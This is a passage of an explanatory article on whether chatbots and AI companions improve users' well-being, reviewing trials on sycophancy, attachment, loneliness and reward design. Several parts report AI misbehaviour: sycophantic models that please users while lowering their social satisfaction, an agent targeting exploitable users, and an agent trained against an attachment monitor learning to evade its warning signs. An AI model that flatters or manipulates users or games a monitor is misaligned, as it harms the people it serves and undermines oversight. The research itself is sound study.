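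SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), a blog article, describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and other psychologists divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with an AI companion built to be as supportive as possible, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became measurably less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

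Comparing chatbots also keeps developers from crediting a feature with changes that come with repeated use, which is a common mistake. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a model that knew nothing about them, and others used one of two personalised versions. Their views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation. A developer who had tested only a personalised model could easily have credited personalisation with the change.

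The main outcome should be something the developer has never used as a reward, such as a questionnaire on loneliness or life satisfaction that people answer weeks later. The questionnaire also becomes a weaker test if the developer uses it to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and 400 people try each one. The version with the best average will score about 0.09 standard deviations above the true average by luck alone. The developer should therefore test the winner again on new people.

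People who leave the trial can distort the result just as much. Suppose the agent has no effect on average, but 10 in every 100 users get worse by one standard deviation and stop answering. The remaining 90 will show an average gain of 0.11 standard deviations. The developer should keep contacting people who stop using the agent, count them in the group they started in, and report how many left each group.

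### How many people a trial needs

Differences between people are usually much larger than the effect of a chatbot, so a trial needs many participants to detect one. A common rule gives the number who must finish in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. If depression scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.2 is a difference of 1 point.

The rule follows from how much group averages vary by chance. With n people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A study has an 80% chance of passing the usual test for significance if the true effect, d, is about 2.8 times that standard error. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7 / d², which researchers round up to 16 / d².

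| Effect (standard deviations) | Finishers per group | Recruits per group if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 223 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,000 |

By this rule, the student trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 if its groups were equal in size, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the companion.

Trials with stricter statistical standards need more people. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, about twice what the rule gives, because they wanted a 90% chance of detecting it and had to allow for testing several outcomes. Measuring people before the trial reduces the number needed. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts it roughly in half.

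An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose an agent makes the 10% of people who use it most worse off by 0.5 standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 6,400 people per group. If the developer recruited only those heavy users, 64 per group would be enough. A trial should therefore include a separate group of the people most likely to be harmed, with safeguards for them, and the developer should name that group before seeing the results.

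### When an early signal can stand in for a later one

Each result can take months, so a developer may want to judge an agent by an earlier signal, such as users' mood the next morning. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome. It works if the agent affects the later outcome only through the signal, and if a given change in the signal, whatever its cause, leads to the same change in the outcome.

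A correlation between the two does not establish either condition. Suppose users who leave a conversation 1 point happier tend to be 0.5 points more satisfied with life a month later. A flattering agent raises mood by 2 points, so the correlation predicts a 1-point gain in satisfaction. But the flattery also makes users less willing to patch up quarrels, which lowers their satisfaction by 1.5 points. They end up 0.5 points less satisfied than if they had never used the agent. Within the group, happier users are still more satisfied, so the harm can't be detected from the correlation.

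The two measures can also be correlated because something else affects both. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, people who said they had followed the chatbot's advice showed larger gains in well-being than those who had not. But this was just as true of people who had discussed hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow advice and to feel better.

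The random assignment doesn't settle whether following advice helps. Personal advice raised the share of people who followed the chatbot's suggestions from 59.5% to 75.6%. Even if following them caused the full 0.11 difference in well-being that the researchers observed, 16 more followers in every 100 people would raise the group's average by only about 0.02, which the trial was too small to detect.

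To check a surrogate properly, a developer has to test whether agents' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on well-being, not just whether people who score higher on one also score higher on the other. The developer could run a dozen randomised trials, each comparing two agents, and record the difference in next-day mood and the difference in well-being after two months. If the difference in mood reliably predicts the difference in well-being, next-day mood can stand in for well-being in tests of similar agents. As with a simulated user's scores, the developer must repeat the check after training an agent to raise next-day mood.

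### Feeling better now and doing better later

Two other large trials measured both the immediate and the later effects of a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and encouraged a relationship with the user, while others were cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics.

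*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 adults in the United States. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with GPT-4o, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no AI for the study.

| Comparison | Soon after a conversation | Over the following weeks |
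|---|---|---|
| Personal advice or hobbies (Luettgau and colleagues) | Well-being 0.09 lower with advice | No clear difference (−0.02) |
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI (Kirk and colleagues) | Mood 2.5 points higher with relationship-seeking AI, though the lift faded | No difference in emotional health (0.00) |
| Emotional or political topics (Kirk and colleagues) | AI 3.9 points more likeable with emotional topics at first | Emotional health 0.06 lower with emotional topics |
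| Sycophantic or neutral AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | People felt better and more understood with sycophantic AI | Satisfaction with real-life social contact 0.20 lower with sycophantic AI |

The immediate result did not predict the later one in any of these comparisons. A developer who went by well-being straight after the conversation would have chosen talk about hobbies over personal advice, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. That developer would also have chosen the relationship-seeking and sycophantic models, which brought no lasting benefit on these measures.

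The finding on relationship-seeking AI is the most precise. The 95% interval for its effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a benefit of even 0.1 is unlikely. People did become more attached to it. They were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth only 4 points more. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation, as is usual in training, would therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model after a month.

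The results for sycophancy come closest to showing that an agent can please people and leave them worse off. Users of the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral model, though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users found other people less satisfying because the AI made them feel almost as well understood as people did.

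This result needs some caution. The researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and they found no effect on two of their main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility. They also chose topics in which users were considering something unwise, so agreement was likely to do harm. Between 10% and 16% of participants dropped out, but the rates did not differ significantly between groups. The sycophantic model was no better or worse than the others for general mood over the three weeks. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, so a reward based on users' choices would favour it.

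*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, suggests one way such harm might begin. After talking to a sycophantic model about a conflict, people were less willing to take steps to repair it than people who had used a non-sycophantic one, possibly because the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they made up with the other person or how their relationships fared later.

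Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect in another experiment. People who had just talked to the sycophantic model felt less need to discuss the problem further and expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Several weeks of short conversations may be too little to affect someone's life, and some people use chatbots far more than that. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavier use in two ways in 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or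 anything they liked).

On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot caused either change, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may make people lonelier, or people whose month is going badly may talk for longer.

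Adjusting for time spent may have biased the comparison between voice and text. After the researchers made this adjustment, voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But voice made people talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. Text users who talk for six minutes are unusually keen, but that is average for voice users, so the adjustment compares different kinds of people. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked, is more reliable.

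In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use by running automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collecting 4,076 survey responses. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. These findings support testing heavy users separately, but the study doesn't show how the chatbot affected them. People also chose whether to answer the survey. Neither project compared mood right after conversations with the main later outcomes, so neither can show whether the two were correlated.

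The evidence on AI companions has similar limits. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters and other personas. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or shared a lot about themselves. But in general, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

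The researchers surveyed each person once, so they could not observe anyone's well-being change. Using chatbots for companionship may have made people unhappy, unhappy people may have turned to chatbots for companionship, or a third factor such as illness may have caused both. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the chatbots this way, which makes the second explanation plausible. A single survey can't establish that people became lonelier after using chatbots, although a summary from Stanford University, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), states that users with few offline contacts "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots".

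*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year. People who were still using chatbots intensively, for companionship or to confide in, had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the link. This is better evidence than a single survey, but only 439 of the original 1,182 people replied. The researchers also measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which changed first. Someone whose friends had moved away, for example, could have become unhappy before turning to a chatbot.

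*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The results suggest that lonely people seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. None of these companion studies compared users' feelings straight after a chat with how they were doing months later.

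### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can't ethically assign people to become dependent on a chatbot, but they can pay existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether people were still messaging ChatGPT.

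Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. People who gave up AI also interacted with more people in person and felt they had more social support. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so an assistant may reduce contact with other people even if users don't treat it as a friend.

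Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Here too, immediate feeling did not change with the later outcome, so a mood estimate would not have shown the change in loneliness.

The result is promising but not firm. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise than planned, but if the true effect is 0.10, a trial with this precision would produce a significant result only about six times in ten. When such trials do produce significant results, they tend to overestimate the effect. The participants also knew which group they were in, and the two-week group received $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group.

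Only 74.3% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. The result would be misleading if the people who left the one-day group had become much less lonely than those who stayed. By a rough calculation, the extra dropouts would have to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed to account for the whole difference, which seems unlikely. The researchers also reweighted the data to allow for dropouts and got similar results.

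The trial included only people who were willing to stop using an AI assistant for $40 a week, so it can't show that assistants make everyone lonelier. Someone who depends on an assistant for emotional support might have refused, and could find losing it much harder.

### Trials that found benefits

The most encouraging results come from chatbots designed specifically for psychological support. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found positive outcomes for these systems. An early example is Woebot, which teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In a 2017 trial with 70 students, depression symptoms fell more over two weeks in those who used Woebot than in those given an e-book about depression. Anxiety did not differ clearly between the groups. A trial this small can reliably detect only large effects, so it may have overestimated the benefit.

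A larger trial in 2025 tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that runs on a language model, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points among depressed people who used Therabot and by less than 3 among those on a waiting list. The gap remained after another four weeks. It is far larger than any effect in the trials of general chatbots, though these participants had more room to improve. But people on a waiting list know they are not getting help, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from what the chatbot taught and how much from attention and hope.

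Both trials measured symptoms over weeks, which is a much better test than a mood score at the end of a chat. Their main results don't show whether the people who felt better after each conversation also recovered, so they don't support using immediate relief as a surrogate for recovery. In Ye and colleagues' much smaller trial, the therapy-based chatbot did no better than the general one on the final questionnaires.

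General chatbots may bring smaller benefits. In the trial of personal advice, well-being two to three weeks later was slightly higher among people whose chatbot knew their circumstances than among those whose chatbot did not (0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.08). But the first group did no better than people who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues therefore think personal information made up for the discomfort of discussing a problem. The advice was mostly safe. Even without the filter that blocked harmful replies, fewer than 1% of participants would have received one.

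One 20-minute conversation is a small dose, and the benefit of good advice may take longer than three weeks to appear. Ruth's agent might persuade her to ask for a lighter workload, but her manager might not hire anyone to share the work until spring.

### A trial for an agent trained on mood

In these trials of conversational agents, researchers never trained the chatbot to make its users feel better. The relationship-seeking version of Llama comes closest because it raised people's mood, but researchers had trained it to seek a relationship. StayWell's algorithm learned from mood ratings, but it only chose among prewritten messages and had no clear benefit. The effect of training a chatbot on a reward based on users' feelings is therefore still unknown.

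To test whether users' lives improve, a developer could randomly assign people to use the model from before the well-being training, use the same model from after it, or keep a daily diary. Comparing the two models would isolate the effect of the reward used in training, and comparing each model with the diary would show whether either is worth using. The main outcomes might be loneliness and life satisfaction, measured after three months and again a month after people lose access. The developer should also record the mood estimate that served as the reward, to find out whether the model that raised it more also improved people's lives more.

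Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,600 finishers per group, or 6,000 recruits in all if 20% dropped out. A trial that size is expensive for a research group but small for a company with millions of users. If the measured difference between the two models were zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07. The developer could rule out an average harm of 0.1, but would still need a separate trial to rule out greater harm to the heaviest users.

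## Changing the objective and limiting what the agent may do for it

If such a trial showed that the mood score rose but users' lives did not improve, the developer would have to change what the agent learns from or restrict how it can earn its reward. The table lists the main proposals, roughly in order of how much work they take to set up.

| Remedy | What it needs | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
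|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for echoing the user's mood | A sentiment model | Agreement that feeds distress | None |
| Monitor for attachment | A second language model, running during every chat | Emotional reliance | 30 invented conversations |
| Limits on sycophancy and reliance | Test conversations and a reliable judge | Harmful replies that raise mood | None for affective rewards |
| Reward for expressing personal values | Simulated users and a values classifier | Polite words that score as relief | Simulated users only |
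| Reward from a predicted outcome | Follow-up answers from many users | Relief that postpones a solution | None for support agents |
| Comparison of whole conversations by later regret | Even more follow-up answers | Relief that postpones a solution | None for support agents |

### A penalty for echoing the user's mood

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose lowering the reward when the tone of a reply is too close to the tone of the user's message:

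R(x, y) = H(x, y) − λ · max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

Here x is the user's message, y is the reply and H is the ordinary reward for helpfulness. E is a sentiment model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1. The threshold τ sets how much similarity goes unpenalised, and λ sets how heavily any excess is penalised. Below the threshold the penalty is zero, so the agent gains nothing by being even colder or by contradicting the user's mood.

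The suggested values are λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3. Suppose Ruth writes that she is about to lose her job and that everyone can see it. A reply that shares her alarm might have a similarity of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A reply that asks what her manager has actually said might have a similarity of 0.2 and no penalty.

Jiao and colleagues call these values a theoretical baseline and ran no experiment to test them. The right value of λ depends on the scale of H, which they do not specify, and on β, the weight on the KL penalty. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, a reward penalty of 0.06 cuts the odds of the alarmed reply by a little under half when β is 0.1, but by a factor of about 400 when β is 0.01.

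The penalty is also a poor measure of sycophancy because it depends on whether the agent's tone matches the user's. If the agent answers Ruth's despair with "You did nothing wrong, and they're lucky to have you", the tones differ, so the flattery isn't penalised. If she writes that her manager has agreed to help and the agent congratulates her, the tones match and the agent loses reward. The formula would discourage replies like the one echoing the illustrator's contempt for her partner, but it would miss most cheerful sycophancy.

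The paper adds a classifier that switches the agent to a "stoic" mode when the user seems highly agitated. In this mode the agent avoids emotional adjectives and unconditional validation. But some agitated users are in crisis, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral agent could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, so they want a safety override for emergencies. They also warn that users may leave for more flattering products, and that the approach could impose Western ideas about emotion on people from other cultures.

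They are concerned about young people, who are still learning to manage their feelings. They consider emotional validation harmless for adults, but this is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that adults who used a sycophantic model had lower social satisfaction. Their evidence of harm to young people is also indirect. It includes a study of 666 people that found a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. This correlation does not concern emotional support and cannot establish causation.

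### Monitoring conversations for attachment

A developer can leave the reward alone and have a second model watch the conversation. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested this on parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments, in this case to a chatbot. They had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship. In another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic but no such relationship formed, and the last ten had neither problem. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the conversation so far and judged five times whether it was parasocial.

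| Votes needed to block | Parasocial blocked | Sycophantic blocked by mistake | Neutral blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Under the unanimous rule, the monitor blocked the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. It blocked one after the opening message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they still trusted. The monitor probably caught them this early because the invented conversations were unusually obvious, since real attachment tends to build up over weeks. Claude models both wrote and judged the conversations, which may also have made the task easier.

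The sample is also small. Ten correct detections out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%, and no false alarms in 20 cases are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. In a public product, even a much lower false-alarm rate could produce more wrong flags than correct ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If a monitor detected all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 150 users correctly and about 1,000 wrongly in every 100,000.

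Rath and colleagues estimate that their method uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, and they did not test how to respond to a detection. With so many false alarms, a gentle response would be safer than ending the conversation. The agent could ask Ruth whether she has talked to anyone else about her manager, which does little harm if the monitor is wrong. The developer should also keep the monitor's output out of the reward, because an agent trained against a monitor can learn to avoid its warning signs while the user grows just as attached.

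### Limits the agent cannot buy its way past

Subtracting a fixed penalty for sycophancy lets the agent trade sycophancy for mood. If flattery raises the mood reward by 0.5 and costs 0.3, the agent still gains 0.2 each time. Anderson and colleagues propose setting explicit bounds on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging a user to escalate, while training pursues several other goals. They do not give a formula, but the standard one for constrained optimisation is

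maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the usual objective, C is the rate of a harmful behaviour and d is the highest rate the developer will accept. In practice, training subtracts λ · C from the objective and adjusts λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. If the limit is 2%, the agent flatters users in 10% of test conversations, and η is 5, the penalty λ rises by 5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.4 in one round. It keeps rising until flattery no longer increases the agent's reward after the penalty is subtracted.

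An agent like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which targeted the exploitable 2% of users, could encourage harmful wishes in every conversation with them and still meet an average limit of 2%. The developer therefore has to apply the limit separately to the users most at risk, such as people who are lonely, very distressed or inclined to defer to the agent.

The limit also depends on measuring C. Sycophancy about facts is fairly easy to test, because the developer can write conversations in which a sad user believes something false. Reliance is harder to judge. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a measured rate of 2% could easily be mostly error, so limits on reliance should cover specific acts, such as discouraging Ruth from calling a friend.

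### Rewarding talk about personal values

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, begin with a case where sentiment scores fail. A classifier gave a perfunctory "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758, but gave only 0.583 to a message in which the user committed to a change and admitted that it would not be easy. Kim and colleagues therefore reward the agent when the user expresses personal values, such as independence or concern for others.

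One model predicts which values to encourage next, and another drafts a reply that might do so. Both learned from support threads on Reddit. The reward for a reply is

R = N₁ + γN₂ + γ²N₃

where N₁, N₂ and N₃ count how often the target values appear in the user's next three messages, and γ is the discount factor, which they set to 1. At each turn, simulated users reacted to a reply that used the Reddit-based draft and to one that did not. If the rewards differed by enough, training made the better reply more likely.

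The fairest comparison is with a version that the researchers trained in almost the same way, but to encourage positive emotion. Users' predicted remaining negative emotion was 1.75 out of 5 with the values version and 1.86 with the emotion version, which was not a significant difference. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.345 with real people's ratings. When a language model compared how well the two versions reinforced values, the emotion version won 49% of the time from the user's side and 51% from the supporter's. The values reward therefore did no visible harm, but there is little sign that it achieved more than the emotion reward did.

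The tests also relied partly on the signal that Kim and colleagues had criticised. A test conversation could end once the user expressed gratitude and had a positivity of at least 0.6, and their own example of a perfunctory "Thank you" would meet both conditions. The researchers excluded conversations that did not finish within 20 turns and did not follow anyone over time.

An agent can also earn a values reward without helping the user act on her values. If Ruth says three times that honesty matters to her, the agent can earn 3 points even if she never tells her manager about the delay. The values may not be hers either, because the model predicts them from what people on Reddit said in similar threads. Two clinical psychologists on the team recommended that the agent ask users what a value means to them and discuss what might get in the way, which seems a better use of values than counting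 mentions of them.

### Rewards from what happens later

Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals that come closer to measuring long-term well-being, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective or helping them tolerate uncertainty. Before using this score, researchers would have to check that replies with these features lead to better outcomes.

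A model that reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out can also provide a signal, though this takes more resources. Suppose it estimates the chance that Ruth will be glad, a month later, about how she handled her manager. The agent asks what she fears he will say. Her mood falls from 5 to 3, but the prediction rises from 40% to 50%. A mood reward would penalise the question by 2 points, while a reward for the change in the prediction would give it 0.1 without waiting a month. Rewarding changes in the prediction is a form of potential-based shaping, so the developer still has to decide which outcome matters.

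The prediction is also a proxy. Confident people may handle their managers better and write more decisively, so the prediction model could learn that decisive writing predicts success. The agent would then earn reward by getting Ruth to sound decisive. To reduce this risk, the developer can train the prediction model on conversations where the kind of reply was chosen at random, and retrain it after each round of training on conversations with the new agent.

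The signal that takes the most resources to collect comes from comparing whole conversations. The developer asks people later how much they regret what they did, then trains the agent towards the kinds of conversation that led to less regret. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after weeks of hearing it the person may wish they had seen the truth sooner.

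Such comparisons are very noisy. Suppose one style of conversation lowers regret by 0.1 standard deviations. A person who received it would report less regret than a person who did not in only 52.8% of comparisons. The developer would need about 2,500 such pairs to reliably detect that the style is better, and an agent has many styles to learn about. An agent could also reduce regret by persuading Ruth that nothing she did could have made a difference. The developer should therefore ask about events, such as whether she has spoken to her manager, as well as feelings.

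### An optional well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being, rather than retrain every chatbot this way. They organise its design around three tensions. The first is over when to measure success, at the end of a reply or weeks later. The second is over whose interests count, because an agent that hears only Ruth's side of a dispute may please her while harming a colleague. The third is over how far the agent should guide people who are entitled to make their own decisions.

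In one design, the user chooses a role for the agent. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them when it matters. The agent briefly explains any disagreement by referring to the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch roles. The provider states what the agent optimises in each role and repeats the same tests after major updates.

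Some people would find such an agent preachy, so Anderson and colleagues leave the ordinary mode as the default. This protects usability, but only people who choose to be challenged benefit. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of participants preferred to continue with the sycophantic style. Someone consumed by a story that grew out of late-night chats is particularly unlikely to look for a coach.

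An optional mode is also hard to evaluate, because people who choose it may already be ready to change. The developer could offer it to a random half of users and compare everyone in the two halves. But if only one in five accepts, and the mode improves their well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, the halves will differ by 0.02. Detecting that would take 40,000 people per group. Recruiting people willing to use either mode and then assigning one at random would be more efficient.

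Anderson and colleagues respond to privacy concerns by saying that follow-ups can be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimise for engagement without auditing its long-term effects. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it does not make new data collection harmless. A short questionnaire answered by a few thousand volunteers is enough to evaluate a mode. But Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to watch for lost sleep, disrupted work and growing dependence, which would mean analysing intimate conversations over long periods. Consent to a questionnaire should not count as consent to this analysis.

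They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the role, see the reasons and can overrule the agent, but they concede that defaults and labels still steer people. The harder problem is that Ruth may switch off the coach when it tells her something she needs to hear. If she can switch at once, the coach protects her only while she likes its advice, but making her wait overrides her present choice. One compromise is to let her decide in advance, on a calm day, whether the agent should ask her to confirm a switch the next morning.

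Anderson and colleagues also argue that a better interface is not enough, because if training rewards approval, the model will keep undermining the interface. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT offers some support, since OpenAI first changed the model's instructions but then restored the previous version anyway. But nobody has compared a coach that relies only on instructions with one trained on later outcomes. Writing instructions takes far fewer resources than training, so a developer should run this comparison before collecting data for a new reward.

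### When the agent changes what people want

An optional mode relies on the user's choice, but a long relationship with an agent can change what the user chooses. Kirk and colleagues address this concern in their paper on human–AI relationships by proposing socioaffective alignment. This means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user influence each other.

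Standard training treats people's preferences as fixed and independent of the agent. Kirk and colleagues argue that a close relationship can change what people want and how they judge the agent. Suppose Ruth spends three months with an agent that writes every difficult email for her, and she becomes less capable as a result. She may then choose the concierge role and rate the agent highly because she no longer trusts her own wording.

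Kirk and colleagues connect the problem to three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging with other people). An agent can support competence by sometimes making help slightly harder to get, so that the user's skills do not fade. It can support autonomy by influencing people only in ways they would endorse if they noticed them. It can support relatedness by easing loneliness without making ordinary relationships, with their conflicts and compromises, seem like too much trouble.

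Given these needs, the developer can ask Ruth before she starts what she wants to be able to do herself, and test later whether she can do it without help. This is a better measure than whether she likes the agent. Her goals may change for good reasons, so the developer should not hold her to the original ones forever. A randomised comparison group would show how much people's goals change without the agent, but not whether any extra change among its users is for the better. Ruth would have to judge that for herself, ideally after a break from the agent.

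### What developers say they train and measure

A training objective determines which replies become more likely, while an evaluation measures the model's behaviour without changing it. Developers' public statements often cover both, along with figures on product use.

| OpenAI's statement | Type |
|---|---|
| It intends to optimise replies for user benefit, not revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit users | Aim for training |
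| It teaches models to encourage real-world connection | Training |
| The updated GPT-5 followed its policy on reliance in 97% of difficult test conversations | Evaluation |
| About 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT | Estimate from usage |
| It pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly | Product measure |

The aim comes from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and deliberately leaves out the details of training. An outsider therefore cannot tell how the company measures user benefit or how much weight it has in the reward.

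OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced the product measure, reminders to take breaks. OpenAI writes that it cares more about whether people have done what they came for than about how long they spend, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also treats people returning regularly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But as with Chai Research's retention figures, the fact that people return often does not show that they are better off.

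For emotional reliance, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them both to train the model and to track its performance. In an automatic test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, compliance rose from 50% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 97%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o. The two results have different baselines and are not directly comparable, but the automatic failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a far steeper drop than the clinicians saw. Because the same guides shaped the training and the automatic test, the test shows that training worked as intended, but not that the guides define a healthy relationship correctly.

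In one of OpenAI's examples, a user would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model replies that it wants to add to the good things people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This seems sensible, but the published figures do not measure whether such answers lead anyone to call a friend.

OpenAI has since made tests for emotional reliance routine. The *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* describes a test in which language models check replies for content that breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. The *GPT-5.1 system card* includes reliance in the safety review before release. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to present itself to under-18s as a substitute for real relationships, and the model should not encourage dependency in users of any age. It did better than its predecessor on a test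 of reliance for under-18s, though OpenAI cautions that the test uses difficult cases and does not estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

The newsletter Platformer points to a conflict between OpenAI's effort to reduce emotional dependence among some distressed users and its effort to build products that people in general will feel unable to do without. These aims can coexist if people depend on the product as they would on a calculator, but they conflict when someone takes every personal decision to it.

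*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in training them. According to Villpress' *Anthropic Revamps Claude's AI Constitution to Address Potential Consciousness*, one of the constitution's core values is genuine helpfulness, which includes balancing what users want with their long-term well-being. This is a training aim, and only a separate evaluation could show whether users benefit.

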